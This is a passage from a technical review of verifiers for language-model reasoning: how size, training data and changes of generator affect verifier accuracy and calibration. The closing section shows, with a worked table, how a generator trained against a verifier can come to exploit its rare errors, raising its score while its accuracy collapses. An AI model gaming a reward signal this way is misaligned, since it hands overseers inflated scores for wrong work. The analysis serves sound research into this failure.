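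Experiments by Zhou and colleagues show the same effect with real samples. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. On the full sets of problems, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong generator. Pairing a cheap generator with a strong verifier can therefore make sense if the verifier costs less than the generator saves.

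Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o, a stronger verifier, made little difference when the generator was strong, or when the problems were very easy or very hard. In those cases neither verifier added more than about 10 points.

### Larger trained verifiers

These results may not apply to trained verifiers. A score-only verifier can't write out its own solution and compare answers, so when it rejects a correct solution, it must be for another reason. Developers can also raise its score threshold if it accepts too many incorrect solutions, which they can't do with a prompted judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect".

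Trained verifiers seem to become more accurate as they get larger. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters on GSM8K and tested them on the harder MATH problems. The larger models classified solutions more accurately and chose better ones in best-of-N. This held for score-only verifiers and for generative verifiers with and without written checks. All the verifiers were tested with the same generator, so the result isolates the verifier's effect better than the OpenAI experiment did. However, the 9-billion-parameter model came from a newer Gemma generation, so some of its advantage may come from better pretraining.

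Gan and colleagues found the same trend in 2026 with Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. With the training data fixed, larger verifiers did better on all four tests.

The process verifiers that Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team released in 2025 show what a larger model does better. The table compares the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions on *ProcessBench*:

| Problems | Correct solutions accepted, 7B | Correct solutions accepted, 72B | First errors located, 7B | First errors located, 72B |
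|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.4% | 97.9% | 72.0% | 78.7% |
| MATH | 90.4% | 88.2% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.5% | 82.0% | 55.7% | 67.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 83.0% | 78.8% | 55.2% | 64.8% |

The larger verifier found more errors on every set, with the biggest improvements on the two hardest. It accepted fewer correct solutions on three of the four sets, but only by about ten solutions on each. In best-of-8, the larger verifier scored 69.3% and the smaller one 67.6%, a difference of only 1.7 percentage points even though the larger one has ten times as many parameters.

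Verifier size also matters outside mathematics. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found substantial gains on multiple-choice legal questions from using 70-billion-parameter verifiers instead of 8-billion-parameter ones. Training on legal data also helped, especially at the larger size.

A smaller verifier can outperform a larger one if it is better trained. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes AI agents that fix problems in real software, and an 8-billion-parameter verifier trained on 18,000 of their attempts. When this verifier chose among 16 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter agent, the share of problems fixed rose from 42.2% to 49.6%. A public verifier with 14 billion parameters reached 47.0%, and one with 32 billion reached 44.0%. The smallest verifier was trained on attempts like those it judged, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect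 of the amount of training data from that of its similarity to the attempts being judged.

### More training data

The effect of more training data depends on what the data adds. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team trained one 7-billion-parameter process verifier on 860,000 solutions with rollout labels and another on at least 3 million solutions with the same kind of labels (about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each). The two scored 40.1 and 40.2 on ProcessBench, far below the verifier trained on a smaller set of human labels. Beyond 860,000 solutions, adding labels with the same systematic errors apparently did not make the verifier better at finding mistakes.

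Gan and colleagues kept their step labels fixed and increased the final-answer data from an equal amount to nine times as much. Accuracy in beam search guided by the verifier rose from about 69% to over 72%. Best-of-N scores stayed roughly the same, as did scores on ProcessBench, which tests how well a verifier finds errors in finished solutions.

A verifier can benefit more from varied training solutions than from better ones. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues trained their verifier on solutions sampled from three stages of the generator's training, at two levels of randomness. Some of these solutions were worse than the finished generator's, but using several stages instead of one raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 78.9% to 81.5%, presumably because the verifier saw a wider range of mistakes.

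Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter generative verifier became more accurate when it trained on several written checks of each solution instead of one. They suspect that the variety stops the verifier from learning the errors in any single check. Adding correct solutions to the training data, so that the verifier also practised solving problems, improved verification on every task, but too much of this practice made it worse.

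### What training adds to solving ability

A model's ability to solve problems is a poor predictor of how well it verifies before it is trained as a verifier. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics, scored only 45.5 on ProcessBench when prompted as a judge. After the Qwen team trained the same model as a verifier, it scored 78.3.

The untrained model was too lenient. It accepted between 94% and 97% of the correct solutions on each of the four problem sets, but on the olympiad-level sets it located the error in only about 19% of the faulty solutions. After training, it located 65% to 68% of those errors and accepted 79% to 82% of the correct solutions. So the untrained model already had most of the mathematical knowledge it needed but lacked the habit of using it to challenge solutions.

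Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues found that even their smallest trained verifier, with 2 billion parameters, chose better GSM8K solutions than Gemini 1.0 Pro did as a prompted judge, although Gemini was the more capable model. Both models wrote out their checks and averaged the results of the same number of checks. But Gemini had also written the candidate solutions, and judging its own mistakes may have put it at a disadvantage.

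Gadetsky and colleagues compared the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without verifier training. The training used no correctness labels, yet it raised the F1 score from 42.8 to 52.6 on MATH and from 29.4 to 42.7 on OlympiadBench. The training signal came from the model's own probabilities, so the untrained model must already have contained information about errors that it did not use when judging one solution at a time.

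The choice of starting model still matters after training. In the TIPS experiments, the "thinking" version of a small Qwen3 model was a slightly worse judge than the ordinary version when only prompted, but a better verifier after training. A developer who chose between them by their untrained scores would have ended up with the worse verifier.

Zhou and colleagues plotted accuracy against solving ability, with a separate line for each level of problem difficulty. No one seems to have done the same for trained verifiers. The size comparisons come closest, because larger models generally solve more problems. But each comparison covers only two or three sizes or doesn't separate the problems by difficulty, so they can't show whether accuracy levels off on hard problems.

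### Trained verifiers on harder problems and stronger generators

Trained verifiers tend to reject a larger share of correct solutions on harder problems. The Qwen team's two released verifiers and the verifier trained on human labels all accepted a smaller share of correct solutions on Omni-MATH than on the easier GSM8K. The verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd labels was an exception, but only because it accepted nearly every solution.

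The cause probably differs from the one Zhou and colleagues found in prompted judges. Harder problems often have longer solutions, which contain more steps that a process verifier could wrongly mark as errors. Correct steps in an olympiad solution may also differ from those in the easier material on which a verifier was trained.

It is much less clear whether a stronger generator lowers a trained verifier's true negative rate, because most studies report only how many problems the whole system solves. Gadetsky and colleagues used their 14-billion-parameter verifier with generators of different sizes and up to 256 samples per problem. With the best search method, the verifier beat majority vote by 6.9 points for a Llama generator with 1 billion parameters and by 4.4 points for a Qwen generator with 1.5 billion. The gains were smaller for larger generators, and majority vote was hard to beat.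 The legal study also found that verifiers helped strong generators much less than weak ones.

These results are consistent with stronger generators making subtler mistakes, but they would also occur if the verifier were equally accurate on every generator. A stronger generator leaves less room for improvement, as in the calculation with two generators. Majority vote also improves when a generator gives the right answer more often, so the verifier has a higher baseline to beat.

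Recent results with reasoning models are mixed. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* paired a score-only verifier of 1.5 billion parameters with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The verifier had trained on solutions from ten models, including that one, and read only the final write-up, without the long reasoning before it. With 32 samples per problem, accuracy was:

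| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |

On the two AIME competitions, the solution the verifier scored highest was wrong more often than the majority answer. Using the verifier's scores in the vote still improved accuracy by about 2 points. A small verifier can therefore improve the vote for a generator twenty times its size, even when it isn't accurate enough to replace the vote.

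Liu's comparison found a similar result with Qwen3-235B as the generator. Both of the Qwen team's process verifiers did worse than majority vote on MATH-500. Both were trained on outputs from much older generators, so the age of their training data may matter as much as the new generator's strength.

Results from *SWE-Lego* suggest that a verifier can remain useful for a stronger generator if the verifier is also larger. Using a verifier to choose among 16 attempts raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate by 7.4 percentage points. A 32-billion-parameter agent, which fixed 52.6% of the problems in one attempt, gained 6.2 points with a 30-billion-parameter verifier. In each case the verifier recovered about 13% of the problems that a single attempt had left unsolved. The developers chose the larger verifier because they had found that stronger agents benefit from larger verifiers.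 These results cover one family of agents and measure problems fixed, not how accurately the verifier judged each attempt.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that the 7-billion-parameter AceMath verifier accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A language-model verifier in the same review accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500. If AceMath's rates held for a generator with an 80% solve rate, 99% of the solutions it accepted would be correct. But the wrong solutions in AceMath's test were deliberately corrupted versions of correct ones. Such errors may be much easier to spot than the consistent, plausible mistakes of a strong generator.

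Settling this question would require measuring one trained verifier's false positive and false negative rates on natural solutions from a wide range of generators, with the same problems and a fixed threshold. Nobody appears to have published this measurement. ProcessBench would allow a first attempt with its twelve older generators, but a test on current reasoning models would need new solutions and labels.

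## Using a verifier on solutions from a different generator

Developers often replace their generators, and many use a public verifier trained on another model's solutions. A verifier should work on any model's solutions if it has learned to check reasoning, but it may not if it has learned to recognise a particular model's habits.

### What changes with the generator

In their survey, Liu and colleagues distinguish between changing the generator, changing the questions within a subject, and changing the subject. These changes often occur together because developers tend to give stronger generators harder problems.

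A new generator may write differently even on the same problems. According to the survey, Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured steps, while Qwen models write longer solutions. Newer models also check their own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models, but in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and the older Qwen2.5 models.

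Some of these differences come from the prompt. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) prompted their Llama generators to put a numbered heading on each step, but prompted their Qwen generators only to reason step by step. The way a solution is divided into steps affects a process verifier's scores. In one of their examples, two solutions to a puzzle about bags of coins correctly reach 203. One spreads the working over several steps and states the answer in a final 31-token step, which the verifier scored 0.68. The other puts the end of the working and the answer in one 283-token step, which the verifier scored 0.12.

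A different generator makes different mistakes, and those of stronger generators tend to be less obvious. The solve rate also changes, which alone can make a verifier's scores misleading.

### What should carry over

Whether a solution or a single step is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) says an advantage of human step labels is that they don't tailor a process verifier to one generator. This is only partly true, because if one model wrote all the labelled solutions, the verifier has been trained only on that model's mistakes.

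The value of a partial solution depends on which generator continues it. From the same correct beginning, a weak generator may finish correctly 20% of the time and a strong one 90%. A verifier trained on the weak generator's rollouts will score this beginning 0.2, which is far too low for the strong one.

The error matters if a developer uses the score to decide how many samples to draw, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) suggests. For a 95% chance of at least one correct ending, the weak generator needs 14 samples, since 1 − 0.8^14 is just over 0.95, and the strong generator needs two. A developer using the old score would draw 14 samples from the strong generator when two are enough.

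Changing the generator can even reverse which of two partial solutions is more likely to succeed. Suppose one solution starts by listing cases and another by setting up an equation. A weak generator might succeed 60% of the time from the list and 20% from the equation, because it makes mistakes in algebra. A strong one might succeed 85% of the time from the list and 95% from the equation. A search guided by a verifier trained on the weak generator's solutions would drop the equation, even though it is the better start for the strong generator.

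### When only the solve rate changes

A score for a finished solution is also a probability, and it depends on how many of the training solutions were correct. Suppose that the scores are calibrated, so that 70% of the solutions with a score of 0.7 are correct. Let the solve rate rise from *p* to *q*, while correct solutions look just as they did before and so do wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a solution is correct become

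new odds = old odds × [*q* / (1 − *q*)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)].

If the solve rate goes from 0.3 to 0.8, the factor is 4 / 0.43 ≈ 9.3. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, which become 9.3, so the score should now be 9.3 / 10.3 = 0.90. Other scores change like this:

| Old score | Correct score for the new generator |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

A developer who accepts solutions that are more likely right than wrong would have set the threshold at 0.5. With the new generator, a solution with an old score of about 0.10 is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the threshold stays at 0.5, the verifier will reject solutions with an old score of 0.3, although four in five of them are correct. The appropriate threshold has changed even though the verifier's true positive and true negative rates have not.

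Best-of-N needs no adjustment in this case, because the formula multiplies the odds of every solution to a problem by the same factor, so the top solution still has the highest score. But a weighted vote can go wrong without the correction. Suppose one sample with a score of 0.5 supports one answer, and three samples with scores of 0.1 each support another. The first answer wins by 0.5 to 0.3 with the old scores but loses by 0.90 to 1.53 with the corrected ones.

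Comparing scores between problems is also less reliable, because a new generator improves more on some problems than on others, so the factor differs between them. If the new generator's style or mistakes differ from the old one's, even the ranking of solutions to a single problem may be wrong.

### A clean test of transfer

To measure transfer, one would train a verifier on solutions by generator A, then have it score solutions by A, B and C to the same problems. Accuracy may drop from A to B because the verifier transfers badly or because B's mistakes are harder for any verifier to spot. Separating these causes also requires verifiers trained on B and C, with the same base model and the same number and kind of labels.

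Suppose a verifier trained on generator A's solutions has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on A's solutions and 0.75 on B's, while a verifier trained on B's solutions reaches 0.78 on B's. Then 7 of the 10 percentage points lost come from B's solutions being harder to judge and only 3 from training on a different generator, though without the second verifier all 10 would look like a failure to transfer.

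It also helps to measure the verifier's accuracy on B's solutions twice, first with the threshold chosen on A's solutions and then with one chosen on a separate set of B's. If the new threshold restores the accuracy, only the calibration was wrong; otherwise, the verifier is ranking B's solutions badly. No published study seems to include this whole test, though several include parts of it.

### A verifier trained on a weaker generator

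Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the nearest experiment in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*. They collected solutions from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, labelled each step using 16 rollouts, and trained an outcome verifier and several process verifiers from the same Llama base model. They did the same with solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Then they used the verifiers trained on Mistral solutions to judge solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a stronger version of the DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when a verifier picks one of 64 solutions. The process verifier in the table is the new kind that the paper proposes.

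| Problems | Verifier trained on | Generator | One sample | Outcome verifier | Process verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | Mistral | 78.1 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Instruct | DeepSeek-Instruct | 82.0 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | Mistral | DeepSeek-RL | 88.2 | 88.1 | 90.7 |
| MATH | Mistral | Mistral | 29.4 | 39.3 | 41.3 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Instruct | DeepSeek-Instruct | 42.8 | 51.5 | 53.5 |
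| MATH | Mistral | DeepSeek-RL | 51.0 | 53.4 | 57.0 |

On GSM8K, the outcome verifier added 10 points with its own generator and nothing with the new one, where the process verifier still added 2.5 points. A stronger generator leaves less room for improvement, so the share of single-sample failures each verifier fixed is a fairer comparison. On GSM8K, verifiers used with their own generators fixed 42% to 52% of these failures. With the new generator, the process verifier fixed 21% and the outcome verifier fixed none. On MATH, verifiers used with their own generators fixed 14% to 19%, while with the new generator the process verifier fixed 12% and the outcome verifier 5%.

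This suggests that the mismatch causes a real loss, but it doesn't measure that loss exactly. The problems that a stronger generator still fails are harder, so its 64 samples may contain fewer correct solutions to them. A verifier trained on DeepSeek-RL's own solutions would have settled the question, but the researchers didn't train one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues use the value argument to explain the smaller gains. The Mistral model often fails after certain steps, so a verifier trained on its rollouts learns to score those steps low, even though a stronger model could reach the right answer from them. This may well be true of the process verifiers, but it can't explain why the outcome verifier did worse. Outcome labels record only whether a finished solution was right, so in principle the outcome verifier should have transferred better. But it gave a single score at the end of each solution,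 and Cobbe and colleagues had found that verifiers of this kind overfit easily. A verifier that has memorised answers, or the look of one model's good solutions, is of little use with a new generator. How much a verifier overfits may matter more than what its labels are meant to measure.

The new process verifier uses an in-between label for each step. If *r* is 1 for a rollout that succeeds and 0 for one that fails, the label is

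(1/η) ln( average of e^(η*r*) over the rollouts ).

When η is close to 0, this is the soft label, and when η is very large, it approaches the hard label. With η = 2 and three successes in eight, the label is 0.61 instead of the soft label's 0.375. On MATH, it beat the ordinary hard and soft labels by about 1.5 points with the new generator, but it had a similar lead with the old one. It therefore doesn't seem to help with transfer in particular, though a more optimistic label might be expected to suit a stronger generator.

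In a second test, verifiers trained on DeepSeek-Instruct solutions chose among solutions by OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which solved 66.2% of the MATH problems with one sample. The new process verifier raised this to 69.1% with 4 samples and 70.4% with 64, so the extra 60 samples added only 1.3 points. A verifier trained on another model family's solutions can therefore help, although this verifier and the generator shared the same Llama base model.

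### Public verifiers on Llama and Qwen generators

Liu, Gao and colleagues tested seven public process verifiers on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, with Llama and Qwen generators of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The verifiers either picked from finished solutions or guided a search, with up to 256 samples.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator, searches guided by verifiers from the Qwen team and from Skywork, another developer, improved a lot as the budget grew. The Math-Shepherd verifier and two from the RLHFlow project did poorly, sometimes worse than majority vote. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Qwen verifiers and the larger Skywork one again did well and the others again did badly. The researchers conclude that process verifiers generalise poorly across generators.

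Their results also support another explanation, that some verifiers were simply better than others. The Qwen team trained its verifiers on solutions by Qwen models, yet they worked well on a Llama generator, and largely the same verifiers succeeded or failed with both generators. The researchers also found that verifiers with higher scores for detecting errors gave better search results. Since the seven verifiers differ in base model, labels and training solutions, the experiment can't show how much any of them lost by being used on an unfamiliar generator.

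Despite any loss from switching generators, the verifiers still improved accuracy considerably. With the best combination of verifier and search, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 80.6% of MATH-500, compared with 66.4% for majority vote. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 91.0%, compared with 83.6% for majority vote. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers appear to have picked the best combinations on the test problems.

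The two RLHFlow verifiers allow a closer comparison because both use the same Llama base model. One was trained on solutions from a Mistral model, which averaged 237 tokens, and the other on solutions from a DeepSeek model, which averaged 333. With the same generator and budget, searches guided by the DeepSeek-trained verifier produced nearly twice as many tokens. One problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The Mistral-trained verifier led the search to a short solution with the answer 660, which is wrong because it contains a 6. The DeepSeek-trained verifier led it to a solution nearly three times as long, with the correct answer, 2220. The verifiers had apparently learned to judge solutions by their length as well as their quality.

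The Qwen team trained a verifier on PRM800K, whose solutions came from a GPT-4 model. It was much better than verifiers trained on rollout labels at finding errors in solutions by Qwen and Llama models, but no better at choosing answers. Liu, Gao and colleagues suspect that its strong mathematical base model helped it generalise. Transfer was also easier in this test because *ProcessBench* had another model rewrite all the solutions into uniform steps. The test shows that the ability to find errors can carry over to other generators, but not that the verifier would cope with each generator's own layout.

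Verifiers trained with DPO may be more tied to their generator. Their scores depend on how probable a solution's wording is, so unfamiliar phrasing can change the score even when the reasoning is the same. Liu and colleagues cite a finding in their survey that such verifiers generalise worse than ordinary ones to another model's solutions, losing up to 7% in accuracy.

### Rejecting unfamiliar mistakes

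Most of these experiments count problems solved. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) comes closer to measuring the verifier itself. Its verifier judges repairs to software, and the researchers changed the source of the wrong repairs while keeping the software problems the same. The verifier's true negative rate fell with every step away from its training data:

| Source of the wrong programs | Rejected |
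|---|---|
| Familiar operators (rules for altering a program) | 91% |
| Operators kept out of training | 84% |
| A generator kept out of training | 79% |
| Real failed repairs by independent systems | 74% |

The verifier accepted 78% of the correct repairs in the last group. Suppose it accepts the same share of correct repairs elsewhere, and 30% of all repairs are correct. Then 79% of the repairs it accepts would be correct when the mistakes are familiar, and 56% when they come from independent systems.

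The paper attributes the whole decline to the change in the source of errors, because the software problems stayed the same. But a failed repair by a capable system may be harder to recognise than a program broken by a fixed rule. The comparison doesn't include a verifier trained on such repairs, which might also have rejected fewer than 91% of them.

### Familiar mistakes and shared blind spots

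Models not trained as verifiers seem to show the opposite pattern. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* prompted models to judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families. Filtering solutions by these judgments helped most when the judge and the generator came from different families, and least when a model judged its own solutions.

The researchers also measured how similar different models' solutions were by converting each solution into a vector and comparing the vectors' directions. Across 108 pairings of a verifier and a generator from different model families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own. For example, two models that misread the kennel problem in the same way will accept each other's wrong answers.

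The strength of the generators may explain part of this. When a strong model judges its own solutions, the mistakes are subtle, whereas the other families include weak generators that make obvious ones. Similar models are also likely to be similarly strong.

The finding fits with the results for trained verifiers if familiarity has two effects. Training on labelled examples of a generator's mistakes helps a verifier, but sharing the knowledge and tendencies that led to those mistakes hurts it. Only the second effect applies to a prompted judge. This suggests training a verifier on the current generator's solutions but building it on a model from another family. Cobbe and colleagues got slightly better results by starting from the generator's weights, but they compared this only with starting from the pretrained model that the generator was built on.

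### Short solutions and long reasoning traces

Reasoning models brought a larger change because they write a long trace before a short final solution. Developers had trained most process verifiers only on short solutions.

Longer solutions alone can lower a verifier's true positive rate. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, independently, and rejects any solution with a flagged step. It accepts 0.99^10 ≈ 90% of correct solutions with ten steps, but only 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of those with a hundred.

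Self-correction is another difficulty. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) tested three process verifiers on long solutions without any errors and on solutions that contain an error and then correct it. The table shows how accurately they judged whether the solutions were correct:

| Verifier | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen team, 7 billion parameters | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 93% | 59% |
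| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | 79% | 27% |

The older verifiers rejected many solutions that corrected their own mistakes, partly because the usual training labels treat everything after the first error as wrong. The figures also provide little evidence of how well the verifiers detect wrong solutions, because all of the solutions in both sets seem to end with correct answers. If they do, a verifier that accepted everything would do well on both.

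In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that existing process verifiers are poorly suited to long traces. They used the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter verifier to score solutions that DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini reasoning model wrote for 1,000 problems. The scores for the two models' traces overlapped heavily, while the scores for their final solutions were easier to tell apart. This is weak evidence, because the comparison tests whether the scores distinguish the two models, while a verifier is meant to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

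In their second, more useful test, the researchers used each of four verifiers to pick the best 1,000 of 59,000 Gemini traces, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each selection. The model scored 68.4% on MATH-500 when trained on a random selection and 67.8% when trained on the Math-Shepherd verifier's selection, so that verifier was no better than chance. The model scored 77.0% with the large Qwen verifier's selection, close to the 78.8% it reached with a set chosen by people.

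When the Qwen verifier read only the final solutions, the result rose to 77.8%, a difference of four problems out of 500. The researchers take this as a sign that process verifiers handle final solutions better than traces, but the results mainly show that a good verifier trained on short solutions can still pick useful long traces. The test measures how useful the traces are for training, not whether they are correct.

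A developer who only needs to choose an answer can avoid the problem by hiding the trace from the verifier. For example, the small verifier that improved the weighted vote of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model received only the final write-up. Zou and colleagues instead trained a new verifier on 10,000 traces with their final solutions. They scored each step of a trace by its similarity to the final solution, its coherence with the previous step, and a quality rating from a model such as GPT-4o. Their 7-billion-parameter verifier selected better training data than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier. However, a trace that leads consistently to a wrong answer will still score high on similarity, because it closely resembles its final solution.

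### The same kind of generator on harder problems

Verifiers sometimes work surprisingly well on new problems. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained verifiers on MATH problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 and used them on all five levels. Reinforcement learning with such a verifier as the reward, and with human supervision only on the easy problems, produced a better generator than either fine-tuning on worked solutions from all five levels or reinforcement learning with final-answer rewards on all five. OpenAI's process verifier also kept its lead on new exam questions in physics and chemistry.

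A likely reason is that hard problems contain many easy steps. A verifier that can check whether a bracket has been expanded correctly can do so in problems of any difficulty. Transfer to a new generator relies on the same ability, but the verifier must also recognise the step when a different generator has written it.

Harder problems usually lower the solve rate too. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, a score of 0.5 should become 0.10, so an unchanged threshold now accepts many wrong solutions. New wording can also make verifiers less accurate. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites work in which process verifiers got much worse when researchers added new scenarios to familiar questions or made the descriptions misleading.

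### Ways to improve transfer

The fix that takes the least work is to label a few hundred of the new generator's solutions by final answer and choose the threshold again. Two hundred labels are enough to estimate the overall solve rate to within about 7 percentage points. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, found that process verifiers often overestimate the chance of success, so they learned a correction from the verifier's internal signals. Their method made the probabilities much more accurate on MATH-500 and AIME problems, but only for verifiers whose rankings were already reliable; recalibration can't fix a verifier that ranks wrong solutions above correct ones.

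There is little direct evidence that training a verifier on solutions from several generators helps. Skywork trained its verifiers on solutions from both Llama and Qwen models, and they worked on generators from both families. The Qwen team's verifiers also worked on both, although they were trained only on solutions from Qwen models. No experiment has varied the number of generators while keeping the amount of data fixed. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that adding new problems to a verifier's training data improved best-of-N more than adding solutions to the same problems. All their solutions came from one family of models, GLM, so the extra ones probably contained few new kinds of mistake.

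*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives the verifier similar questions and steps to consult when it judges a new one, without changing the training data. The paper reports better results than existing methods on several datasets. These overall results don't show how much the method helps with new generators rather than new questions, and it can only help with a new generator if the stored examples include similar mistakes.

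*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a verifier on newly generated mistakes. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the generator, rewrites correct steps from MATH solutions to make them wrong, and another, the verifier, judges the results. The generator receives a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the verifier accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. The verifier receives 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The two models take turns training, and the verifier also trains on mistakes from earlier versions of the generator so that it still catches them. On a problem about dice, the generator's errors progressed from miscounting the odd faces to misreading the rules, and then to taking a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one.

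The researchers used the verifier to guide GPT-OSS and Gemma models, which were not used in its training. With each of the four generators, it beat a verifier trained on search-generated data by 1.8 to 2.9 points, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems. This modest but consistent gain is evidence that a verifier trained on a small model's mistakes can guide larger models from other families.

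The paper's claim that the older verifier became harmful with a stronger generator doesn't hold up. The paper puts this verifier 7.6 points behind the best prompting method with Gemma-3-27B, based on a printed average of 72.6. The verifier's five scores actually average 79.9, less than a point behind. The adversarial verifier accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, and Juneja and colleagues suspect that their writer was too small to produce such mistakes.

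Generative verifiers might transfer better because they can work through unfamiliar reasoning before they judge it. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested this on translations from ordinary language into formal logic. The table shows the probability that a verifier scores a random correct translation above a random incorrect one; guessing would give 0.5. The last column averages the results on six datasets in styles the verifiers hadn't trained on.

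| Verifier | Familiar style | Unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Generative, version "+HN" | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Score-only process verifier | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Score-only outcome verifier | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The generative verifiers did better on unfamiliar styles, but the basic one's score fell by 0.21, three times as much as the process verifier's. It did better mainly because it started higher, but on one of the six datasets the process verifier beat it 0.77 to 0.60. The "+HN" version (presumably "hard negatives", or difficult wrong examples) lost only about half as much as the basic one. Together with the adversarial results, this suggests that the choice of wrong examples matters at least as much as the type of verifier. However, the wrong translations were artificial, so the test doesn't show how well the verifiers handle a new generator's mistakes.

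Explicit rules are another way to avoid depending on style. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) learns small sets of Python checks from GPT-4.1's outputs, and these often worked on other models' outputs. The largest improvement was 54.4 points of F1, but some sets transferred weakly, and a few made no difference or made results slightly worse.

Retraining on the new generator's solutions removes the mismatch. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model both to write programs and to compare them, using the same samples for both, so the verifier always learns from the current generator. Liu, Gao and colleagues consider it too expensive to train a new process verifier for every generator.

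The work needed to retrain a verifier for a new generator depends on the type of label. For an outcome verifier in mathematics, a program can label new solutions with almost no effort, and retraining is usually the safest choice. Rollout labels take more compute because every step needs several completions. Human step labels take the most work to replace, but they are also the ones that should stay valid when the generator changes, so a developer can keep them and add a smaller set that covers the new generator's mistakes.

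## Training the generator against a verifier

Developers can also use a verifier's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the generator more likely to produce solutions like the high-scoring ones. This is the hardest kind of transfer for a verifier, because training moves the generator away from the solutions the verifier learned from and towards whatever the verifier scores highly, even by mistake.

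### How a score becomes a reward

Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned their generators on the samples that a verifier scored highest, a method called expert iteration. The outcome verifier picked the best of 96 solutions to each problem, while the process verifier picked the best of 96 versions of each step, for up to 15 steps.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also learns from low-scoring solutions. The generator writes a group of solutions to one problem, and a solution with reward *r* gets the *advantage*

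A = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes every token of a solution more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a verifier scores four solutions to the kennel problem 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.24. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Training therefore makes every sentence of the first solution more likely, including any that are wrong.

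GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as the generator before training. If β is the strength of this penalty, ideal training gives each solution a probability proportional to

old probability × e^(score / β).

Suppose that 40% of a generator's solutions to a problem are correct and score 0.9, and 59.9% are wrong and score 0.2. The remaining one in a thousand is wrong but contains something that earns a score of 1. Weakening the penalty then has this effect:

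| Penalty β | Average score | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.48 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 99% | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 2% | 98% |

This verifier misjudges only one in a thousand of the original samples. A little training against it greatly improves the generator's accuracy, but more training sharply reduces it. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score will not notice when accuracy starts to fall.

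### Fixed and retrained verifiers

One precaution is to keep retraining the verifier on the generator's latest solutions. Uesato and colleagues did this after every round when they started from a model given only five worked examples. They kept the verifier fixed when the generator had first been fine-tuned on human solutions, because retraining had made no significant difference in preliminary experiments. They found this result somewhat surprising and gave no figures for it.

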